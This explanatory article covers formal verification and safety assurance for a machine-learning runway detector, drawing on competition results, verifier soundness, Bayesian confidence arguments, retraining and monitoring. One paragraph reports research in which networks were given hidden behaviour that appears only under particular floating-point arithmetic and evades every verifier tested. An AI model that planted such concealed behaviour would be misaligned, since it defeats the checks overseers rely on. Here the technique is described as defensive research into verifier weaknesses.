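A test of the runway detector covers only the pictures in the test. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, including untested inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) cites the warning in DO-178C, aviation's software standard, that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. It also says that engineers cannot apply formal analysis directly to behaviour learned from data. They can, however, apply it to the network's arithmetic, because a trained network is a long but exact formula.

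### What a verifier does

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network's structure and weights, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have. It proves that the property holds for every input in the set, returns a counterexample (an input in the set for which the property fails), or gives no answer, usually because it ran out of time.

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

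y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5 and x = −1 gives y = 1, but infinitely many values of x remain untested.

The interval arithmetic used in certified training gives a quick first bound. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. But this isn't a counterexample, because both neurons could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

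The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and the second is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two halves cover every allowed value of x, so the property holds.

Branch and bound repeats these steps automatically. The verifier calculates bounds, sets aside any part of the problem that the bounds settle, splits the rest and tries again. It can split the range of an input, as here, or treat a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately. It usually searches for counterexamples too. If the property had been y ≤ 0.8, splitting could not have proved it, but trying x = 1 would have disproved it.

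Tighter bounds mean less splitting. The leading verifiers use bound propagation with straight lines instead of plain intervals. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the property without splitting. The x cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, represent how each neuron depends on the input. In a deep network, the lines fit less closely after each layer, so verifiers still need to split.

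Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it could not prove a true property of the two-neuron network. Branch and bound can be both, but only with unlimited time, because the number of cases can double with every neuron. An attack program that reported "robust" whenever its search failed would be complete but unsound. Soundness matters more than completeness for a safety argument, because an unsound verifier may approve a bad network, whereas incompleteness may only leave a good one without a proof.

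### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions with other aircraft. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible turn advisories. One property, roughly stated, is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because there are only five inputs, engineers can state this property for a whole region of flight situations instead of only those close to one recorded example.

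In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check ten such properties. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex as the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, but adds that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

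The competition, which began in 2020, runs each verifier on many combinations of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later it had 13 verifiers and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

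The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because almost a third of the problems concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Results varied widely between sets of problems, as the winner's scores show:

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
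| Classifier for small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with certified training | Not stated | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while the winning verifier failed to solve 77 of 200 cases on transformers a thousandth the size of VGG-16. One set of problems consists partly of networks that the set's designers rewrote to be harder to verify, without changing what the networks compute.

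The designers of several sets also chose their images for difficulty, so the shares do not predict how often a proof would succeed on a new network. For the networks with certified training, the designers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14% for one network. They deliberately included many of the slow cases in the competition.

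### Proofs about what cameras see

The work closest to the runway detector comes from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) studied a network that decides whether the runway is visible in a picture. They considered the changes caused by camera movement, rather than letting every pixel vary independently. For a flat surface such as a runway, a geometric formula gives the new position of every point in the picture. As the camera turns, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. The researchers enclosed this curve between straight-line segments and passed these bounds to a verifier.

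They could prove the answer stable for only 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it rotated by up to 1°. The network had not been trained for robustness, which may explain part of this. A failed proof also doesn't show that the network would make a mistake, because the segments include some pictures that no camera movement would produce. For traffic-sign networks, Durand and colleagues tried six kinds of movement, of up to 5° or 1 metre, on 100 images and obtained no proofs, though 178 of the 600 attempts ran out of time.

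Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, had more success with a network that finds 23 points on a parked aeroplane. Another program uses these points to calculate the aeroplane's position relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64-by-64-pixel images. Luo and Liu pasted people and vehicles into the photographs, then tried to prove that the points stayed accurate enough for each original photograph, its altered versions and every blend of them.

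| Altered pictures and permitted error | Proved | No error in 100 random blends |
|---|---|---|
| One, with an object beside the aeroplane; up to 10° and 4 to 20 metres | 99.5% | 100% |
| The same, with a tenth of the permitted error | 10.3% | 88.7% |
| Four, each with an object overlapping the aeroplane; full permitted error | 51.6% | 100% |

Luo and Liu attribute the gap between proofs and tests to loose bounds. Average times ranged from about 9 seconds to 4 minutes per image. The set of blends is also odd, because it contains pictures with a half-transparent lorry but not pictures with the same lorry parked a metre to the left.

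The VNN-COMP problems include a simplified version of YOLO, the object detector that Paterson and colleagues chose for their stop-sign example. The winner proved 66 of the model's 72 properties. Each property requires that at least one box still identify the object when the pixels change, but places no limit on false boxes elsewhere. A similar proof for the runway detector would therefore cover misses but not false alarms.

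The aeroplane and YOLO networks take much smaller pictures than a real camera produces. The aeroplane photographs were originally 1,920 by 1,200 pixels. If a 64-pixel-wide picture has a 60° field of view, a 45-metre-wide runway seen from 3 km away is less than one pixel across. The runway company would need a larger picture, which would make the proof harder.

### How much a proof covers

The runway aircraft travels about 7 metres between camera frames, so a proof for movements of 10 cm covers a tiny part of one approach. In one VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, and no robot holds its camera that still. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties.

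Engineers can cover a larger range by dividing it into pieces and verifying each one. This works well for a single angle, but for a range of 10° about each of three axes, steps of 1° give 1,000 pieces for every photograph. Even then, the result applies only to the scenes in those photographs.

Another approach puts an image-generating network in front of the network that uses the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark for an aircraft taxiing by camera, the combined network has just four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The winner solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Each proof covers a continuous range of positions and headings, so it is much closer to a claim about the operational design domain. But it covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply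 to a wet taxiway if the generator was never trained to produce one.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof also needs an exact property, and "the detector marks the runway if there is one" is not exact. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that neither text nor a model can define every way a runway may look under different sensors, weather and light.

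Proofs of local robustness avoid the problem by starting from a labeled photograph. But if the annotators marked the start of the pavement instead of the landing point, the verifier will prove that the detector reliably points to the wrong place.

Properties are easier to write for sensor readings. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. One property requires the prediction to move in the right direction when the readings change, and another requires it to stay within an expected range for given readings. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, finding 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. An engineer can examine each counterexample to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

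The runway company defines a miss as more than two seconds without a correct marking, so at ten frames a second its property also has to link more than 20 consecutive frames. A new version of the competition's format for writing properties, released in 2026, can describe several networks, or several runs of the same network, in a single property. Engineers could therefore write the runway property for a given sequence of frames, but proving it would be much harder than proving a property of one frame.

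### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some have made mistakes. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, and its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

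False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, which anyone can detect by running the network on them. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed images on which attacks succeeded, so nobody had a counterexample that could expose a false proof. ACT's additional proofs may be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

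*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. It revealed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. A verifier that passes such a test may still have other bugs.

A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write out its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. For the two-neuron network, the written proof would contain the split at x = 0 and a few inequalities for each half. On the right-hand half, a counterexample would need

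y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5

Combining these gives 1.5 < 1, which is impossible. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, some such combination produces a contradiction. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the pieces cover the whole input set.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving a large, highly optimised verifier free of errors is usually impractical, but doing so for a small proof checker is feasible. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first neural-network proof checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, built for the Marabou verifier.

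Proofs can be very long because verifiers record many intermediate results that turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a way to remove these results, which shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes working on a simplified network first, using any verifier to establish that the property holds, and only then writing out a proof.

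VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Until the best verifiers produce them, the runway company could run two verifiers and compare the answers. It should choose two that share little code. SuperSimple, for example, calculates bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

### The network that runs on the aircraft

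Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in the aircraft. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers usually store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In a common 32-bit format, a computer that works out 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Processors that do many additions at once may change the order, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different computers, or even on two runs on the same computer.

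Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular precision or order of operations. Such a network is harmless in exact arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem. The attacker must be able to alter the weights and know how the deployed computer does its arithmetic.

Rounding seems to matter much less when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that compares the gap between a network's top scores with a limit on the network's sensitivity. On ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes about a hundred thousand times smaller than those normally considered, and a search at the usual sizes found none.

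Murray then added very large numbers to a digit-recognition network so that they cancelled out in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But for 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network, with rounding, classified differently. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

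Murray's remedy is to demand a larger gap between the scores:

score gap > L × ε + allowance for rounding

Here L bounds the network's sensitivity, ε is the size of the change, and the allowance covers the worst effect of rounding anywhere within ε of the input. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The certifier takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where further measurements before deployment recover most of them. So far it works only for fully connected networks, which are uncommon in image detectors, and the certifier's code has no formal proof.

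Quantisation is a bigger change than rounding because it creates a new network, and a proof about the old one no longer applies. The company should therefore verify the quantised version. Quantisation can even help. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, which uses whole-number multiples of a fixed step and has known limits on its rounding error. Whole numbers also add up to the same total in any order, provided the total does not exceed the largest number the computer can store.

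### What a proof could support for the runway detector

A company planning such proofs can consult ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard that describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 of the series, a 2021 technical report, surveys a broader range of assessment methods, including statistical tests. The company still has to decide which properties are worth proving for its own detector.

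| Claim about the runway detector | Could a proof support it? |
|---|---|
| On these 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps never removes the marking | Yes, if the verifier can handle the detector |
| On these photographs, adding even grey haze up to a stated strength never removes the marking | Yes, for haze that follows the formula |
| On these photographs, turning the camera by up to 1° never removes the marking | Perhaps, but Durand and colleagues managed this for only 1% of images with a simpler network |
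| The detector marks every runway in its operational design domain | No, because nobody can define the set of all such pictures |
| The detector misses the runway in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | No, because this depends on how often each condition occurs |

The haze claim is fairly practical to verify because blending a photograph with plain grey takes a single number, the strength of the haze. The verifier therefore varies one quantity rather than one per pixel, and it can divide the range of strengths into small intervals and prove the claim for each. But real haze is thicker over distant objects, so the company would need a more elaborate formula or tests in real haze to cover that.

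Proofs can also strengthen a statistical test. Suppose the company picks one random frame from each of 2,995 approaches that represent normal service, and proves that camera noise within the budget cannot remove the marking from any of them. By the zero-failure rule, it can be 95% confident that such noise could remove the marking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such frames. The proofs cover every noise pattern within the budget, not just the sample an ordinary test would try on each frame. At 100 seconds per frame, they would take about three and a half days on one machine. The result applies only to single frames and camera noise, so the company still has to count misses over whole approaches.

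## Combining the evidence and keeping it valid after retraining

By this stage the runway company has development records, test results and perhaps some proofs. It still has to work out how much confidence they justify together, and how much of that confidence is still justified after it retrains the detector.

### The two legs of nuclear safety cases

When a nuclear plant's safety depends on software, the UK regulator asks for two kinds of support. The 2006 edition of its principles, quoted in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014), calls them production excellence and confidence-building. To show production excellence, the supplier follows accepted design standards, runs a quality assurance programme and tests every function of the system. For confidence-building, people independent of the supplier check the finished software, preferably by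 different methods, and review the design process and the test programme.

Each of these two "legs" contains both process and product arguments. They differ mainly in who does the work. An independent team is less likely to repeat the supplier's mistakes.

If assessors find a weakness in how a component was produced, the principles call for measures aimed at that weakness. Suppose the runway company kept no record of disagreements between its annotators. Having new annotators relabel a sample of the images might make up for this, but extra test flights labelled by the same people would not.

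Some weaknesses are too basic for other evidence to make up for. Guerra and Sheridan compare two instruments with similar gaps in their paperwork. One manufacturer followed a sound process years ago but has since lost the documents, so tests and field experience can fill much of the gap. The other never kept track of its versions, so even if its test results look excellent, nobody can tell whether they apply to the instrument on sale.

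Certified components still need to be checked. Guerra and Hinde, in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, report significant weaknesses in the development of a system already certified to the second-strictest level of IEC 61508. They recommend checking compliance with standards, checking behaviour and searching for vulnerabilities, and using any weaknesses in the development process to decide what to test.

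*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a case where the evidence fell short of the target. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor, licensed in the early 1990s, was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the weaker target on evidence such as the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code, and statistical tests later supported it. But nobody had stated how confident the regulators were in the 1 in 1,000 figure, or how confident they needed to be.

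### A Bayesian calculation

Bayes' theorem offers a way to put a figure on that confidence. Suppose a reviewer reads the runway company's process records and judges that there is a 70% chance that the detector is good and misses 1 runway in 10,000. Otherwise it is bad and misses 1 in 100. The company then tests it on 500 representative approaches without a miss. The probability that the detector is good becomes

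(0.7 × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) / (0.7 × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ + 0.3 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰) = 99.7%

By the zero-failure rule alone, 500 approaches without a miss would rule out only miss rates above about 6 in 1,000. Combining the evidence supports a stronger claim, but most of the gain comes from assuming that a bad detector would miss often enough for the tests to reveal it.

| Miss rate of a bad detector | Its chance of passing 500 approaches | Resulting confidence that the detector is good |
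|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 37% | 86% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 79% |

The records and the test results are identical in all three rows. Process records might persuade a reviewer that the detector is probably good, but the reviewer can rarely tell from them how bad it would be if it were not. The company's comparison of detectors trained with different seeds could give a rough idea.

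### Assuming the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids guessing. The reviewer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "70% sure that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000". A calculation then finds the result for the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. For the claim of 1 miss in 1,000, the least favourable prior puts the other 30% just above 1 in 1,000, as in the last row of the table. On that basis the company needs about 2,330 approaches without a miss to reach 95% confidence. The classical test needs 2,995, so the process evidence saves a little over a fifth of the flights. (Unlike the classical figure, this 95% is a degree of belief about the detector itself.)

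The saving depends on process evidence that the miss rate is below the claimed limit. If the reviewer is 70% sure only that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a detector that meets the claim could be exactly at the limit and one that fails it could be barely above. No test could tell them apart, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 70% however many approaches the company flies.

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a different quantity, the probability of failure on the next demand. With no test results, it is at most

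x + y − xy

where y is the claimed failure rate and x is the doubt about it. For the runway detector, x is 0.3 and y is 0.0001, which gives about 30%, because a bad detector might miss every runway. After 500 approaches without a miss, the limit drops to about 1 in 2,700. The least favourable bad detector is now one that misses about 1 runway in 420. A much worse one would probably have failed the test, and a much better one would add little to the risk.

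In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before testing, the expert can safely assume no better than 1 failure in 95 demands. Fifty successful demands improve this to about 1 in 1,750. More successes bring it closer to 1 in 2,000 but never past it. To go further, the expert must also give some probability to the system having no faults, which is hardly plausible for a learned vision component.

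The least favourable alternative was 1 in 1,000 for one question about the detector and 1 in 420 for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of observations. The company therefore cannot use the same pessimistic prior everywhere.

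All these calculations treat approaches as independent. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier results in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a conservative assessor with weak evidence about correlation can eventually even lose confidence as successes accumulate, because a system slightly worse than the limit could also produce very long runs of successes.

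### When two arguments share an assumption

Two arguments that each leave 10% doubt leave 1% when combined only if the doubts are independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied an argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on verification. The oracle, the person or program that judges whether each test result is correct, could be wrong, and so could the specification that the verification depends on.

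In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Together they leave 4.5%, about three times the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, verification makes no mistakes when the specification is right, and 4,602 tests produce no failures. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 9.8%. The second case would apply to the runway company if annotators followed the same faulty instructions for marking where the runway begins in both the training and the test images.

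Passing every test can even reduce confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Wright found a set of prior beliefs for which 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 67%, because they raised the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. They found this example by computer search and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Still, if the detector never misses a runway in low sun, the company should check that its counting program works, for instance by feeding it recordings with the markings deleted.

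The most important assumption that the company's two arguments share is that the company described the operational design domain correctly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the description is wrong, perhaps because it overlooks cleared runways with snow on both sides. The company collected its training data and chose its test approaches to match the description, so if the description is wrong, neither argument supports a claim about real approaches. Together, the arguments therefore cannot justify more than 90% confidence, however strong they are otherwise.

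Comparing the description with a year of airline records might raise that ceiling, but more flights of the same kind would not. If the comparison cut the 10% to 2%, the ceiling would rise to 98%.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts evidence by where it falls in the chain from a cause, such as missing training data, to a weakness in the model, to a wrong output and finally to an unsafe action.

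| Category | Example for the runway detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Misses in 2,995 representative approaches | Rare conditions, which few of the approaches include |
| Weaknesses of the model | Miss rate at each sun angle; proofs about camera noise | The overall miss rate in service |
| Measures during operation | The geometric monitor and the share of misses it catches | Whether retraining will produce misses that it catches less often |
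| Measures during design | Extra training images with low sun | Whether they worked |

Burton argues that no single category of evidence is normally enough. The team starts with a trained model and gathers evidence from the first three categories. If the case is still unconvincing, the team changes the design or narrows the conditions of use, then measures again. Results in one category also change what the others have to achieve. For example, if a simple check can filter out most false alarms, the team can train the detector to miss fewer runways, even though it will then raise more false alarms.

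The categories help a reviewer spot gaps, but they don't determine how much each item should count. Burton calls the step from the evidence to the real failure rate a "leap of faith" that the team should make as small as possible. Burton also complains that safety researchers have yet to define detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers improve individual scores without showing that failures become rarer.

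### Assurance 2.0 and the case against numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of building an assurance case. Each step has a main claim, supporting claims and often a side-claim, which records the conditions that make the step valid. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses a case by its logic, its ability to withstand challenges, its remaining risks and the probability that it is right. Assessing the logic and the challenges comes before calculating the probability.

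Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, choose the arithmetic according to how the supporting claims relate to each other.

| Relationship | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Evidence that overlaps completely | Keep the higher figure | 95% and 90% give 95% |
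| Claims about separate conditions | Average, weighted by each condition's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| A chain in which every claim must hold | Multiply the confidences | Five claims at 95% give 77% |

They then multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim. In their example, if the assessors are only 90% sure that the two items are independent and sufficient, 99.5% becomes just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from one item alone. If independence is the only thing in doubt, this figure is too low, because even completely overlapping evidence would justify 95%.

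Other methods represent uncertainty separately from disbelief. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes one that accumulates independent evidence but averages dependent evidence.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods and found that all of them could give implausible results. For example, averaging one claim at 95% and another at 50% gives 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each smaller claim would have less evidence, so assessors should not give them all 95%. They also insist that a seriously weak claim should fail the logical check before anyone calculates an average. Both replies rely on the assessors' judgement.

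People who assess safety cases seem to share some of these doubts, since few participants in surveys and experiments were enthusiastic about quantitative methods. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. But planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that high confidence in even basic claims about uncertain future outcomes would be very hard to reach.

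Numbers are most useful for comparing doubts. Even if the 10% chance of a wrong domain description is only a rough estimate, it shows that the company should check the description before flying another 500 approaches. If the company cannot reduce the doubt, it can weaken the claim, as at Sizewell. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of assessors who are 90% confident that a system meets one safety level and, with some further assumptions, 99% confident that it exceeds the level below.

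### Dividing the effort

The company can use four questions to decide where to spend its time and money.

1. How bad would a failure be? If one wrong output could cause an accident, the company should first add a monitor or reduce the component's authority. The worse the remaining consequences, the more it should spend on independent checkers and on separate sources of data.
2. How rare are the failures that matter? The company should calculate how many tests the claim needs. If it can afford them, testing should carry the claim, and process work should concentrate on labels, data separation and version control. If it would need millions of tests, it has to rely on the design of the surrounding system, on proofs of narrow properties and on process evidence, and should claim less.
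3. How much access does it have? A company that buys a finished model may see neither the weights nor the training data. Manufacturers have little reason to help a customer who buys only a few units, as Guerra and Hinde found with nuclear instruments. The buyer then has to run its own tests and should at least insist on notice of every change of version.
4. How often will the model change? A yearly update leaves time for a fresh set of 2,995 approaches. Monthly updates would need almost 36,000 a year, so the company should invest in an automated pipeline, a large supply of new recordings and monitoring.

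The answers can pull in different directions, as these examples show.

| Component | Where most of the effort should go |
|---|---|
| Advisory runway detector, updated yearly | Representative test approaches, with independent checks of the labels and the domain description |
| The same detector, updated monthly | The retraining pipeline and trials of each new version on recorded flights |
| Small network that can command a turn, never updated | Proofs over its whole input range, and a conventional program that can overrule it |
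| Purchased model with no access to its training | Black-box tests in the buyer's own conditions, and a fallback that works without the model |

After answering the questions, the company should list its remaining doubts and work on the largest one that it can reduce at a reasonable cost.

### What survives retraining

A test result or a proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining the detector produces new weights, so the old results are no longer direct evidence about the product. Process evidence concerns the pipeline, so part of it still applies after retraining.

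| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Miss rate on test approaches | Measure it again |
| Proofs about camera noise | Run the verifier again |
| Audit of the labelling instructions | Still valid for the old images; check that annotators followed the instructions for the new ones |
| Tests of the monitor's code | Still valid if the code is unchanged |
| Share of misses that the monitor catches | Measure it again, because the new detector may fail in different ways |

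*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes how to work through such a list after a change. For some items, an engineer already has a method for deciding whether the old evidence still holds. For the others, the engineer has to consider the cost of new evidence, which may be low for an automatic check and high for a physical test. For the runway detector, it makes sense to rerun the proofs and the recorded approaches automatically and save new flights for changes that the recordings cannot cover.

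The conditions in which a component is used can change even when its weights do not. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates changes in the software, in how people use it, and in how testers judge its answers, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. For example, if an airline starts flying to airports further north, the detector's weights stay the same, but the old mix of test conditions no longer represents the airline's approaches.

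The company should not reuse its confidence in the old detector as the prior for the new one. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that data from an old system are often a poor prior, and recommends estimating the effect of the change instead. A record of previous retraining can help. Suppose 18 of the last 20 retrained detectors turned out to be good in full-length tests, so the reviewer raises the prior from 70% to 90%. If a bad detector misses 1 runway in 500, a test of 500 approaches without a miss then gives 96% confidence that the new detector is good, instead of 86%. The higher prior is reasonable if the next update is similar to the previous ones, but not after a switch to a new architecture.

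### Change control plans for medical devices

US medical device regulation formally provides for expected updates. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

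Suppose a company sells a model that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera, and wants to add two more types. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of such a model varied more on an unfamiliar camera, so each retrained model needs its own test. The company's plan for the update names the cameras and keeps the device's purpose and patients the same. It fixes the training procedure, the rules for collecting and labelling images, and a test with 300 diseased patients for each camera, from clinics that supplied no training images. A new model may miss at most 20 of the 300 on any camera, including the original one. A model that misses 10% of diseased patients would have about a 3% chance of meeting that limit on a given camera. The plan also sets a limit on false alarms and explains how the company will tell users about the update and restore the old version if necessary.

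The risk assessment has to consider how one change could harm something else. Training on the new cameras might make the model worse on the old one, so the test includes all three cameras.

Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the pipeline and the pass mark before the new model exists, and the manufacturer then produces fresh product evidence for each version. Process evidence alone is never enough to release an update. The plan still depends on the quality of the test. A manufacturer that keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually release one that passed by luck, so the plan should limit the number of attempts and require new test patients after a failure. Detecting glaucoma as well would be a new purpose, which falls outside the plan.

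### What monitoring adds

Once its detector is in service, the runway company can check assumptions that it could not check beforehand. If 100 aircraft each make four approaches a day, they produce enough approaches for the zero-failure test in eight days. The company can run a new detector on these aircraft without displaying its markings, then compare the markings with the runway's position from satellite navigation and the airport database. This provides evidence from real operations before any crew relies on the new version.

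After release, the company needs to set a monthly number of misses that triggers an investigation. At 1 miss in 2,000, the fleet would have about six misses in a month of 12,000 approaches. If the trigger is 13, chance alone will cause an investigation in fewer than 1% of months. If the miss rate rises to 1 in 500, the count will reach 13 in more than 99% of months.

Changes in the miss rate take longer to detect in rare conditions. Low sun affects only about 120 of the month's approaches. If the detector normally misses the runway in 2% of those, five or more misses will occur in about one month in ten even when nothing has changed. The company would need several months of data to notice that the rate had doubled.

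Monitoring also has to record ordinary approaches, because the detector's failure rate cannot be calculated from failures alone. Monitoring finds problems only after crews have encountered them, which may be acceptable for an advisory display but not for a component whose first failure could be fatal.

A long service record can support later claims only if somebody has tracked the changes. For the two strictest safety levels, Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, cite a recommendation of a million operating hours, at least two years of experience and detailed records of even minor changes. If the company retrains its detector every month, no version will reach two years of experience, so the company would have to argue that the versions are similar enough for their experience to be added together.

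### Questions for a finished case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, recommend looking for "defeaters", which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that its support is inadequate. A reviewer of the runway detector can look for them with questions like these:

- Which weights did each test and proof use, and are they the ones in the aircraft?
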